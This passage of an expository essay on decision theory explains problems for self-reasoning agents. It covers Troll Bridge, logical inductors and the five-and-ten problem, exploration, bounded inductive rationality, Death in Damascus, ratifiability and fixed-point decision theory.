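The version with probabilities is more damaging. This agent assigns probability 0 to anything its logic refutes and 1 to anything it proves. The chicken rule again makes it cross if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, and stay if it assigns probability 0 to staying. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays in a tie. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

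Suppose the agent has proved that crossing yields −10, and crosses anyway. Crossing can't have had the higher expected utility, since −10 is less than the 0 it would get by staying, so the chicken rule must have made it cross. The troll then blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10 without supposing that it has a proof, so it stays.

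An agent that weighed the risk would do better. If it saw a chance *p* that the chicken rule would make it cross, it would value crossing at 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 10 − 20*p*, and would cross whenever *p* was below one half. The agent in this example refuses to cross however small *p* is, and would refuse even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, because it is certain that the explosion would happen if it crossed.

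The chicken rule is part of the problem, since it gives the agent a "bad reason" for crossing, which the argument can rely on. But removing the rule brings back the spurious proofs. Demski shows that changing how the agent breaks ties doesn't help either, because the troll can punish crossings that result from a tie. He also extends the argument to agents that sometimes cross at random to see what happens.

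Agents whose logical beliefs are less rigid may avoid this problem. Demski claims that a learning agent based on logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to unproved statements, could cross the bridge safely for a long time, then stop for good once it finds the proof. *Passing Troll Bridge* calls his argument sketchy and says that some such agents might get across. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski accepts that loose enough reasoning can block the proof, but he objects that it is unprincipled to make an agent's beliefs less accurate just to get this one case right.

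### Is the agent reasoning badly?

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* thinks the agent that relies on proofs is perfectly sane, because it would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea. This would mean it had also proved its own logic consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the agent would be right to expect an explosion if it crossed.

Demski answers with an example from chess. A player sees that putting her queen in danger would force checkmate in four moves. She thinks that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she decides against the move. Her mistake is to treat the move as evidence about her skill before working out whether it is any good.

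Under questioning, Demski concedes that a player can reasonably expect to play badly after a certain move if she has independent grounds for thinking that she makes it only on bad days. He objects only to circular reasoning, in which the move looks bad because she would play badly afterward, and she would play badly afterward only because the move is bad. He allows that the agent that relies on proofs may avoid this circle, since it can't prove that the bridge is safe and so has an independent reason not to cross. The agent that uses probabilities has no such reason, because it can take a calculated risk.

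Another commenter suggests that the agent's conditionals are right for an outside observer but not for the agent. An observer who knows the code and sees the agent start to cross should infer that its logic has failed and expect an explosion. While deciding, the agent should consider only what crossing would cause. This seems the most useful way to put the problem, and it agrees with Eisenstat's diagnosis, but it doesn't explain how the agent can separate the effects of its action from the action's other logical implications.

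### Letting counterfactuals disagree with proofs

Demski's later answer is to stop deriving action counterfactuals from proofs. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* starts from Eisenstat's suggestion that they are subjective, much as a Bayesian's initial probabilities are. Probability theory requires a person's beliefs about a horse race to be consistent with one another, but it doesn't determine what those beliefs are. An agent's beliefs about what would happen under each action could likewise be free, within a few constraints. One constraint is that if the agent believes an action would have a certain result and then takes that action, the result must follow, because otherwise experience has refuted the belief.

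On this view, an agent can expect +10 from crossing even when it supposes it has proved that crossing yields −10. The argument then fails. If the agent has that proof and still crosses, it may have done so because it expected +10. That isn't a bad reason, so the troll would leave the bridge alone. A PA proof that crossing yields −10 therefore no longer implies that crossing does yield −10, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and the agent never finds a proof that crossing is bad. It crosses and gets +10.

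However, Demski argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, a bookmaker can offer it bets that lose money whatever happens. He therefore wants the two to agree in every situation that actually arises, and to differ only within suppositions like the one about the proof.

Demski also worries that such an agent might not learn. Suppose it plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly against a perfect predictor, with $1 in one box and either $10 or nothing in the other. It starts out believing, as a causal decision theorist would, that two-boxing always pays $1 more than one-boxing. If it one-boxes and gets $10, it concludes that two-boxing would have paid $11. If it two-boxes and gets $1, it concludes that one-boxing would have paid nothing. Each result fits its belief, and it never sees what the other choice would have paid. Demski thinks a good theory should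 let the agent learn that one-boxing pays more.

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* objects to an agent that would keep its expectation of +10 even with a proof of −10 in front of it, and asks why anyone should trust its judgment elsewhere if it can set aside a proof here. Demski replies that he knowingly accepts this. Any agent whose expectations always follow what it can prove will refuse to cross, so a solution has to break that connection somewhere. In this problem the agent never has a real proof to ignore, because the argument for one fails. He would have the agent give experience priority over deduction and trust its expectation because it has crossed similar bridges safely.

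The commenter proposes letting the agent stop thinking, or erase its recent thoughts, when a line of reasoning looks harmful. Demski answers that this also amounts to ignoring the proof, and is harder to get right. The troublesome proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its beliefs were reliable enough to tell harmful reasoning from useful reasoning.

Demski's reply works for bridges, where an agent can build up a record of safe crossings. It is less reassuring for an action that is too dangerous to try even once, such as pressing a button that might destroy the world. A proof may be the only evidence the agent will ever have about such an action, so the agent needs some way of knowing when to trust the proof.

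Demski had not built a theory that does all this when he wrote in 2021. His most concrete idea was to read the agent's expectations from conditional bets. A bet on what happens if the agent crosses would be refunded if it stays, and the bet's price wouldn't automatically change when someone proved that crossing is bad. He thought such an agent would probably still need the chicken rule, but that it could cross the bridge because it might also cross for a good reason.

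## Probabilities for one's own action under logical uncertainty

The conditional bets Demski had in mind come from *logical induction*, a method Garrabrant and colleagues proposed for assigning probabilities to unproved statements. An agent that uses it can be 70% confident that its own code will output "5" and can revise that figure as it keeps thinking, but it can still end up taking the $5.

### A market in unproved statements

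A hypothetical market opens once a day and sells shares in mathematical sentences, including sentences about what computer programs output. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction outputs theorems, which gradually reveal what many of the shares are worth.

A *trader* is a program that takes the prices so far and outputs how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. Suppose the market always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader bought one share a day. It would risk 50 cents a day until the proof appeared, then gain 50 cents a day forever. This trader *exploits* the market, because it could gain an unlimited amount while risking only a limited loss. Formally, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings each day under every assignment of true and false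 that fits the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, describes the condition as ruling out unlimited profits for any efficient strategy with a finite tolerance for risk. An algorithm can meet the condition by simulating more and more traders and choosing prices at which their combined orders earn almost nothing.

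Many other properties follow from this condition, because a trader could otherwise profit from any pattern that a fast program can find. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes far longer to run on each new input, and no general proof of the pattern exists. A trader that buys "the output for input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" wins every time, so the market eventually prices each such sentence near $1 by day *n*, long before anyone could finish running the program. If no fast program can predict the late digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

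### What the market expects of itself

Some of the sentences are about the market's own prices, and these could cause a paradox. An example is "on day *n*, this sentence costs less than 80 cents". If the price that day is below 80 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy it, but if the price is 80 cents or more, the sentence is false and they should sell it.

Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the paradox by requiring each trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. A trader that buys at 79 cents and sells at 81 must then do neither at some price in between. They prove that the prices of such sentences converge to 80 cents, eventually so closely that no efficient trader can predict whether a price will be above or below 80.

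A logical inductor also has beliefs about its own future beliefs. In the long run, its price for a sentence today matches the price it expects at any given later date. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying now and selling later, or the reverse. The inductor can still expect the price to move, but not up or down on average. Roughly speaking, given that it will later be more than 95% confident of a sentence, it is already at least 95% confident of that sentence. Paradoxical sentences are an exception. Given that the sentence above will be priced at 80 cents or more on day *n*, the inductor assigns it a probability near 0.

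These guarantees apply in the long run, so prices can be badly wrong on any finite number of days. A market would still be a logical inductor if every price were set to zero on day 23. An agent with one important decision to make therefore has no guarantee that its beliefs will be accurate on the day it decides. Garrabrant and colleagues also point out that their algorithm forms beliefs but doesn't make decisions.

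### A bet that never settles

The obvious way to build an agent on top of the market is to read conditional expectations from its prices. The probability of outcome X given action A is the price of "X and A" divided by the price of "A". Suppose this comes to 0.6 and a trader thinks it is too low. The trader can buy one share of "X and A" and sell 0.6 shares of "A", which costs nothing overall. There are then three possible results:

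- If the agent takes A and X follows, the trader gains 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.
- If the agent takes A and X doesn't follow, the trader loses 0.6.
- If the agent doesn't take A, both kinds of share are worthless and the bet is void.

Garrabrant's version of the five-and-ten problem depends on void bets. Every day the agent takes either $5, for a utility of 0.5, or $10, for a utility of 1. It takes the $5 if the market's expected utility is higher given the $5 than given the $10, and otherwise takes the $10. Suppose one trader owns most of the money in the market and bets that the utility will be 0.5 if the agent takes the $5 and 0 if it takes the $10. The trader bets enough to hold the prices there.

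1. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the $5.
2. Its utility is 0.5, so the trader's first bet was accurate and loses nothing.
3. The agent didn't take the $10, so the second bet is void.
4. The trader still has its money and makes the same bets the next day.

Other traders may correctly predict that taking the $10 would give a utility of 1, but they can't earn anything from that prediction because their bets on the $10 are also void. So they never become rich enough to correct the price. Since no trader exploits this market, it is a logical inductor, and the agent keeps taking the $5.

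The example shows that some logical inductors mislead the agent, not that a typical one does. Garrabrant assumes the worst about which traders hold the wealth, because how it moves between them is hard to analyze. The payoffs are also so simple that a market could get them right by always staying consistent with the theorems already published. But an agent needs this kind of market for consequences that it can't prove in time and has to learn from experience, and it gets no experience of actions it never takes.

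### Taking each action now and then

*Epsilon-exploration* means taking each action with some small probability ε, so that its consequences are sometimes observed. In the market, this means the bets on the $10 occasionally settle. Each time, the rich trader loses almost $1 per share, and eventually it can no longer hold the price down.

Garrabrant's agent can do this without a source of randomness. It takes any action to which the market gives a probability below ε, which is the chicken rule with a low probability in place of a proof. Suppose the agent would otherwise take the $5. Then the sentence "the agent takes the $10 today" is true exactly when the market gives it a probability below ε, so the sentence behaves like the paradoxical one above. Its probability converges to ε, and the agent takes the $10 on roughly a fraction ε of days, in a pattern that no efficient trader can predict.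 Once the bets have settled often enough to correct the estimates, the agent takes the $10 on almost all days and the $5 on at most about a fraction ε of them. With ε at 1%, it averages about 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 5 = $9.95.

The agent must not be able to foresee when it will explore. If it explored on every hundredth day, the rich trader could price the $10 correctly on those days and at $0 on the rest. The trader's bets would be either accurate or void, and the agent would take the $5 on 99 days out of 100. Demski and Garrabrant explain that an agent that knows it isn't about to explore can treat its situation as a different case, where what it learned from exploring doesn't apply.

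A reader of *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) suggested that an agent could be uncertain about its action without ever exploring. It would give each action an infinitely small probability, so that conditional expectations exist but the unwanted actions never happen. Garrabrant replied that uncertainty without real exploration would be unjustified. The uncertainty also wouldn't last in the market, because if the agent never took the $10, a trader could sell shares in "the agent takes the $10" for a cent each day and always keep the cent.

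### What exploration costs

An exploring agent sometimes does things it has good reason to avoid. Suppose it can shut itself off for good, and it tries that option on 1% of its decisions. Its chance of still running after 100 decisions is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

In the same discussion of *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant considers an agent that simulates other worlds in which its random draw came out differently. It could learn from the exploration in those worlds and almost never explore in its own. But this works only if nobody else learns from those worlds, because anyone who can also work out what the agent does in them might punish it for that in its own world. Garrabrant thinks this possibility is awkward to rule out for an agent that is part of its environment.

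The other drawback is that the agent learns from exploration only what happens when it takes an action *unpredictably*. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that explores in this way and applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. A theft that results from exploration may go well for the agent, since the interviewer can't foresee it and may not think a single anomaly deserves punishment. But an agent that concluded from this that stealing is worthwhile, and made it a habit, would not get the job.

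Garrabrant gives an example with numbers. The agent again takes $5 or $10, but it also receives $100 multiplied by the probability that the market gave to its taking the $5. The market is the agent's own, so the predictor knows no more than the agent does. With ε at 1%, the possible payoffs are these:

| | Market is 99% sure of the $5 | Market is 99% sure of the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the $5 | $104 | $6 |
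| Agent takes the $10 | $109 | $11 |

Suppose the agent at first takes the $5 almost every day and gets $104. The market can't predict when the agent will explore, so the agent still gets the $99 bonus on the rare days it takes the $10, for a total of $109. The agent learns that the $10 is worth $5 more and switches to it. The market then comes to predict the $10, and the agent's usual payoff falls to $11. Exploring no longer helps, because taking the $5 now brings only $6. The agent's estimates are accurate at every stage, but it ends up $93 a day worse off.

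This is close to Newcomb's problem, and the agent acts like a two-boxer although it ranks actions by conditional expectations. A random draw cuts the action off from its usual causes, so conditioning on a randomly chosen action gives nearly the same answer as intervening. Garrabrant claims that a true source of randomness lets an agent implement causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist may therefore see nothing wrong with taking the $10, since on any given day it pays $5 more. If the predictor could foresee the exploration, the agent would get about $105 whenever it explored by taking the $5 and about $10 whenever it explored by taking the $10, so it would learn to take the $5.

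Exploration has the same effect in the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to predict and imitate the agent. If the two begin by cooperating, each gets 2. The opponent fails to predict a random defection, so the agent gets 3 and learns to defect. The opponent then learns to expect defection and defects too, and both end up with 1.

One suggested remedy is to let other agents foresee the exploration. In *Predictable Exploration*, the agent decides using an earlier, cruder stage of its market, which others can simulate if they run their own markets for longer. On its own, this only makes the agent less intelligent, so the post combines it with exploration over policies, in which the early market chooses a policy that determines the action. But the later stages of the agent's own market can also compute what the early stage decided, and therefore which actions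 the agent won't take. The problem of conditioning on those actions then returns.

### Exploring less and less

An agent could reduce its losses from exploration by exploring less often as it learns. Readers of *What Would I Do? Self-Prediction in Simple Algorithms* asked how fast ε, the probability of exploring, can shrink, since any ε above 0 seems enough to avoid conditioning on something false.

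The exploration probability can easily shrink too fast. *Density Zero Exploration*, which credits its idea to Garrabrant, points out that the total amount of exploration has to be infinite. If the agent explores with probability 1/2ⁿ on day *n*, then it explores at most once on average, however long it runs, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. A rich enough trader can afford the loss.

A rate of 1/*n* looks safer, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Garrabrant showed that it fails too, because traders can choose which days to bet on. Suppose they cause trouble only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The exploration rates on those days again add up to 1. One trader prices the good action at nothing on those days. Another keeps the probability of the good action just above the level at which the agent would explore. To do this it has to buy shares that turn out to be worthless, but they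 are so cheap that its total loss stays limited. The agent then never tries the good action on any of those days. (Garrabrant's own example uses days that are much further apart.)

The agent therefore has to explore infinitely often within every set of days that a fast program can pick out. Garrabrant says it can do this while exploring on a share of days that shrinks toward zero. This removes the average loss from exploring, but an agent that never stops exploring will sooner or later try an option it can't undo. What it learns still applies only to unpredictable actions.

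### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses no conditional bets. Its agent faces an endless series of decision problems. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define the rewards the other options would have given.

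The agent draws on a large set of *hypotheses*. Each is a fast program that recommends an option in every problem and promises a reward for taking it. To count as rational, the agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis goes on promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has to go on testing it by doing what it recommends. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

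Oesterheld and colleagues call such an agent a *boundedly rational inductive agent* and show how to build one with an auction. Every hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even one that has lost all its wealth can eventually bid again. The total allowance per round shrinks toward zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating its rewards in the long run.

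In the five-and-ten problem, with rewards of 0.5 and 1, four of the bidders might be these:

| Recommends | Promises | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 | Never loses wealth, since it receives 1 and pays at most 1 |
| $5 | 1 | Loses wealth whenever it wins with a bid above 0.5 |
| $5 | 0.5 | Breaks even if it wins with a bid of 0.5, but the first bidder comes to outbid it |
| $10 | 0 | Bids nothing, so it has no influence |

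The last bidder rates the $10 as low as Garrabrant's rich trader does. The trader's rating set the market price that the agent relied on, but in the auction the same rating is only a low bid, which can't stop a more optimistic hypothesis from winning. A hypothesis that is too optimistic can also win, but the agent then acts on it and the hypothesis loses wealth.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general result that covers this case. Suppose that in every problem the agent can quickly identify an option that yields at least some known reward whenever the agent takes it. One hypothesis recommends that option and predicts exactly that reward. The option never yields less than predicted, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimate is never below the guaranteed reward, and since the agent doesn't overestimate in the long run, its average reward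 can't stay below that amount. With the two bills, the guaranteed reward is 1, so the share of rounds in which the agent takes the $5 shrinks to zero.

The promises matter because the agent can't fairly compare hypotheses by their average rewards alone. A bad hypothesis can look better than a good one if the agent tests the bad one mostly on problems where every option gives a high reward and the good one mostly on problems where every option gives a low reward. A promise sets a standard for each hypothesis that takes the problem into account.

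The same result implies that the agent learns to one-box in Newcomb's problem, since one-boxing reliably pays more on the occasions when the agent does it. The usual theory of repeated choice judges an agent by its *regret*, which is how much more reward it could have gotten from the best option. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this standard can fail when rewards depend on predictions. In one of their examples, an agent takes option 1 with probability *p*. Option 1 gives a reward of 1/4 + *p*/2, and option 2 gives *p*/4 more than that. The agent's average reward is highest at *p* = 1, where it gets 3/4. But its regret is *p*²/4, which is lowest at *p* = 0, where it gets only 1/4. Minimizing regret would mean getting as little reward as possible so that the option not taken looks less attractive. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore don't require a rational agent to randomize, although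 randomizing would let it keep regret low.

The theory doesn't constrain any single decision, because an agent can make any finite number of mistakes and still meet both conditions. It also covers only the reward in the current problem, not the effects on later ones, which makes the testing requirement look safer than it is. The agent has to test a hypothesis that promises a high reward even if the option it recommends is disastrous. The theory can treat the result as one low reward among many only because it assumes that another problem always follows.

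The agent also needs more computation than its hypotheses. If a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, it could always recommend a different action and predict the maximum reward for it, and the agent would never test the hypothesis.

The guarantee is also weak where payoffs depend on what others predict. In Garrabrant's example with the $100 bonus, taking the $5 pays well only if the predictor expected it, so the agent is guaranteed only the $10. When two of these agents play the prisoner's dilemma, each is guaranteed a long-run average payoff of at least 1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives both of them more than that, including steady cooperation. Which pattern they reach depends on their design, and the two conditions don't favor one over another.

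## Beliefs about one's own action that make themselves true

In several of the last section's problems, an agent's reward depended on what someone else had predicted about it. An agent's prediction of its own action can also help cause that action. For example, a swimmer on a high diving board is more likely to dive if she is sure she will than if she expects to climb back down.

Let *p* be the probability that the swimmer gives to diving, and let b(*p*) be the probability that she then dives. Her belief is accurate if b(*p*) = *p*. Such a belief is a *fixed point*, meaning a belief about one's own action that comes out true when one acts on it. Suppose that for this swimmer

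b(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

She then has three fixed points, at 0, 1/2 and 1. If she is 60% confident, her real chance of diving is about 65%. If she notices this and becomes 65% confident, her chance rises to about 72%, then to 80%, and continues toward 1. If she starts at 40%, the same process takes her to 35%, then 28%, and on toward 0. The fixed points at 0 and 1 are *attracting*, because nearby beliefs move toward them, and the one at 1/2 is *repelling*.

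If b is continuous, it has at least one fixed point, because a curve that starts at or above 0 and ends at or below 1 must meet the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to beliefs about many events at once. Lloyd's decider, which does the opposite of whatever is forecast, has no fixed point because its b jumps from 1 to 0.

### Why accuracy isn't enough

The swimmer would be right whether she expected to dive or to climb down. She can't use more evidence about herself to choose between these beliefs, because the evidence will depend on which one she adopts.

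Forecasters often measure accuracy with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best expected score to someone who reports her honest probability. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. At a fixed point, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

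This is 0.25 for the belief at 1/2 and 0 for the other two. So the rule favors certainty, but it ranks certainty of diving and certainty of climbing down equally, even if the swimmer would much prefer to dive.

A scoring rule can also favor a belief that is wrong. The proof that honesty gives the best score assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. Suppose instead that a forecast of *p* makes the event's probability b(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*. The only fixed point is 0.6, where the expected score is 0.24 (lower is better). A forecaster who says 100% raises the probability to 80%, so she knows her forecast is too high, but her expected score improves to 0.20.

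In an extreme case described by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of making it equals his confidence that he will. Here b(*p*) = *p* for every *p*, so a rule that requires only self-consistency allows him any level of confidence. He obviously has a reason to be confident, but that reason comes from his desire to live.

### Death in Damascus

Other problems have only one fixed point, and it may be a state of indecision. The best-known example is Death in Damascus, in which Death waits wherever he predicts the agent will go. The original story comes from a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, quoted in Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019). A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains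 that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives survival a value of 10, death a value of 0 and the journey a cost of 1:

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Suppose again that the prediction is 90% reliable, and let *p* now be the man's probability of fleeing. His probability that Death is in Aleppo is then 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The causal calculation gives staying a value of 1 + 8*p* and fleeing a value of 8 − 8*p*, so fleeing looks better when *p* is below 7/16 and staying looks better when *p* is above 7/16.

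If he is certain to do whatever looks better, b(*p*) is 1 below 7/16 and 0 above it. At exactly 7/16 both options are worth 4.5 and he could do either, so 7/16 is the only belief about his own choice that he can act on without necessarily proving it wrong. A man who instead conditions on his action values staying at 1 and fleeing at 0 whatever *p* is, so he stays.

### Decisions one can stand by

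Richard Jeffrey proposed that an agent should choose only what he calls a *ratifiable* option, one that still looks best when she supposes she has decided on it. Supposing that decision, she asks what each act would bring, including acts she has decided against.

In Newcomb's problem with a 95% accurate predictor, someone who has decided to one-box is 95% confident that the million is there. One-boxing is then worth $950,000 and two-boxing $951,000, so one-boxing isn't ratifiable. Two-boxing is ratifiable, and Jeffrey hoped that requiring ratifiability would make evidential decision theory agree with causal decision theory here.

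In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable. If the man has decided to stay, he values staying at 1 and fleeing at 8. If he has decided to flee, he values fleeing at 0 and staying at 9. With a random device that Death can't foresee, he could flee with probability 7/16, and that decision would be ratifiable, but the problem may rule this out. In a variant that Schwarz considers, Death's predictions are only 60% reliable, but Death's sister is watching and will strike the man down at once if he ends up unsure what he'll do. Choosing either city then seems far better than remaining undecided, yet neither choice is ratifiable.

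Adding a safe option makes the problem worse. Suppose the man can also pay Death to spare him, which would leave him with a life worth 4. Whatever he believes about where Death is, at least one of the cities has a causal value of 4.5 or more, so causal decision theory recommends refusing. But Death finds nine out of ten people who refuse. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) replies to an objection of this kind by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. He argues that causal decision theory recommends the gamble only if it is neutral about risk, so its defenders can either adopt a risk-averse version or deny that taking the safe option is rational.

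Other philosophers want a theory whose advice doesn't change as the agent makes up her mind. Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, argues that they would have to give up Savage's sure thing principle. Roughly, this is the principle that someone who would prefer A to B if she learned that an event happened, and also if she learned that it didn't, should prefer A to B without knowing which.

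### Deliberation as a process

Brian Skyrms treated deliberation as a process that can itself produce information. Arntzenius and Joyce later built on his model to deal with problems like Death in Damascus. The steps are these:

1. The agent starts with a probability for each of her options.
2. She uses these to work out how probable the relevant states of the world are, such as where Death is.
3. She calculates the expected utility of each option.
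4. She raises the probability of options that look better than her current average prospect.
5. She repeats this until nothing changes.

The process needs act credences, so Levi would reject it at the first step.

Suppose the man in Damascus starts with a probability *p* of fleeing equal to 0.20. Fleeing is then worth 6.4 and staying 2.6, so the value of fleeing minus the value of staying is 3.8. If he repeatedly adds 1/32 of this difference to *p*, recalculating it each time, *p* rises to 0.32, then 0.38, and on toward 7/16. If he adds 1/8 of the difference instead, *p* jumps to 0.675, where staying looks better by 3.8, so the next step takes him back to 0.20, and he alternates between these two values forever. Armendt notes that a continuous process of this kind always settles down in Death in Damascus, and that a process with separate steps also does if the steps shrink suitably.

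At the equilibrium, the man has no reason to prefer either city. But he still has to be in one of them tomorrow, and *Dicing with death* points out that something other than deliberation must break the tie. Joyce accepts that either act is permissible at that point.

Armendt uses the process to answer a well-known objection by Andy Egan. Mary is considering shooting her rival Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. She is a good shot, but most people who try to murder someone have a brain lesion that also ruins their aim. She doubts that she'll shoot, so she thinks she probably doesn't have the lesion, and causal decision theory tells her to shoot. Egan finds this plainly irrational.

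Armendt replies that the advice is right only for the beliefs Mary starts with. Once she notices that she is inclined to shoot, she has evidence that she has the lesion, and the theory then recommends not shooting. Egan's intuition comes from updating on that evidence for her. This answers the charge that the theory simply recommends shooting, but the theory still permits it if Mary deliberates until the two options are tied.

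### Depending on where one starts

In Death in Damascus, the process ends in the same place wherever it begins, but in other problems the result depends on the starting point. Suppose two copies of an agent each choose *a* or *b* without communicating. Each gets 2 if both choose *a*, each gets 1 if both choose *b*, and otherwise they get nothing. An agent that gives *a* probability *p*, and expects its copy to do the same, values *a* at 2*p* and *b* at 1 − *p*. If it starts at 0.4, *a* looks better and it becomes certain of *a*. If it starts at 0.3, *b* looks better and it becomes certain of *b*, which gives it half as much. The agent deliberates correctly in both cases, and the results differ because of an initial probability that it never had to justify.

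In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden examine theories on which what an agent ought to do can depend on what the agent believes it will do, and they argue against causal decision theory. Lauro and Huttegger (2020) reply in *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory* that a decision problem can leave some features of rational deliberation open, which undermines the argument. A slight change in the rule for adjusting probabilities may then change the outcome of deliberation. This weakens a criticism based on one particular rule, but it also makes the model less useful as a guide to action.

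Evidential deliberation has a similar difficulty in Newcomb's problem. Ellery Eells argued that an agent who fully knows her own beliefs and desires will two-box even if she follows evidential decision theory. The predictor can only have foreseen her choice through those beliefs and desires, so once she knows them, her choice gives her no further evidence about whether the million is there. This is called the *metatickle* defense, after the idea of a tickle in one's finger that occurs whenever the money is there.

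*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) explains why Skyrms thought this fails. In Skyrms's model, the gap between P(million | one-box) and P(million | two-box) closes only as the agent becomes certain of what she'll do. One-boxing looks better as long as the gap is more than 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.001. An undecided agent therefore moves toward one-boxing, and the gap shrinks as she does. When it reaches 0.001, the two options are tied and she stops, almost sure that she'll one-box. Only an agent who starts out nearly certain that she'll two-box ends up two-boxing.

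Huttegger's defense is that she shouldn't stop deliberating just because the options are tied, since she has more to learn about herself as long as her choice is correlated with the million. In his model, the gap between the million's probability given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing keeps closing as she reflects, whatever her probability of each act. She may lean toward one-boxing for a while, but once the gap falls below 0.001 she starts to lean the other way, and she ends up certain she will two-box wherever she began.

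This requires the agent to believe that nothing affects her choice except her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she endorses. Huttegger accepts that the result can fail if she thinks the predictor knows something about her decision-making that she can't discover by reflection. The defense also doesn't carry over to every problem. Khan applies the model to Death in Damascus and supposes that the two conditional probabilities approach each other at the same rate. The result then depends on the sum

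P(Death in Aleppo | stay) + P(Death in Aleppo | flee)

If the sum is above 0.9, the agent becomes certain of staying, and if it is below 0.9, she becomes certain of fleeing. At exactly 0.9, she keeps whatever probability she started with. If the predictor is 90% reliable about both cities, the sum is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, so she becomes certain that she'll stay in Damascus. But she also thinks that Death, who predicts people very reliably, is equally likely to be in either city, which is hard to accept as the result of learning more about herself.

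### Choosing the best self-consistent belief

An agent with several fixed points doesn't have to drift into one of them. It could compare them and pick the best. This is the idea of FixDT (short for *fixed-point decision theory*), which Demski has set out from ideas that he, Garrabrant and others developed. The agent doesn't begin with a probability for each event. It begins with the function b, its view of what would happen if it believed various things. It then chooses a belief *p* under two constraints:

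- *p* must be a fixed point, so that believing it doesn't refute it.
- Of the beliefs that pass this test, *p* must have the highest expected utility.

If the swimmer prefers diving, she chooses to be certain that she'll dive. In the game with the copy, if each copy's belief settles what both will do, an agent using FixDT chooses to be certain that it will play *a*, whereas deliberation from a bad starting point would have led to *b*.

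A plan to choose whatever belief has the best effects, accurate or not, fails if the world responds to the agent's real belief. An agent that picks *p* because it expects b(*p*) to follow already expects b(*p*), so that is its real belief. The result will then be b(b(*p*)) instead of b(*p*).

FixDT also redefines an agent's actions as the parts of the world that follow its beliefs, so the agent needs no separate list of actions. Suppose engineers wire a robot's motor to turn on whenever the robot's probability that the motor will turn on exceeds 3/4. Then "the motor is on" and "the motor is off" are both self-fulfilling beliefs, and the robot acts by choosing which to believe. If the motor instead turns on with exactly the probability the robot assigns, every probability is a fixed point, and choosing the best one is the same as choosing the act with the highest expected utility.

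Predicting oneself correctly isn't enough for this kind of control. A commenter on *On decision-prediction fixed points*, an informal post with a similar idea, objects that someone can know exactly what she'll do and still wish she would do something else. If someone knows she'll lie in bed all morning, and believing otherwise wouldn't get her up, she has no better fixed point to choose.

### Finding out which beliefs come true

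The robot has to learn what its motor responds to, but it can observe only whether the motor turns on, not the true function b. Suppose the correct hypothesis has fixed points at 0 ("off") and 1 ("on"), while under a rival hypothesis the real probability is always half of what the robot believes. If the robot gives both enough weight, it no longer regards "on" as self-consistent, because believing 1 would seem to make the real probability lower than 1. It therefore settles on "off", and the motor stays off. Both hypotheses predicted this, so the observation doesn't favor either one. The mistake persists for the same reason as in the five-and-ten problem.

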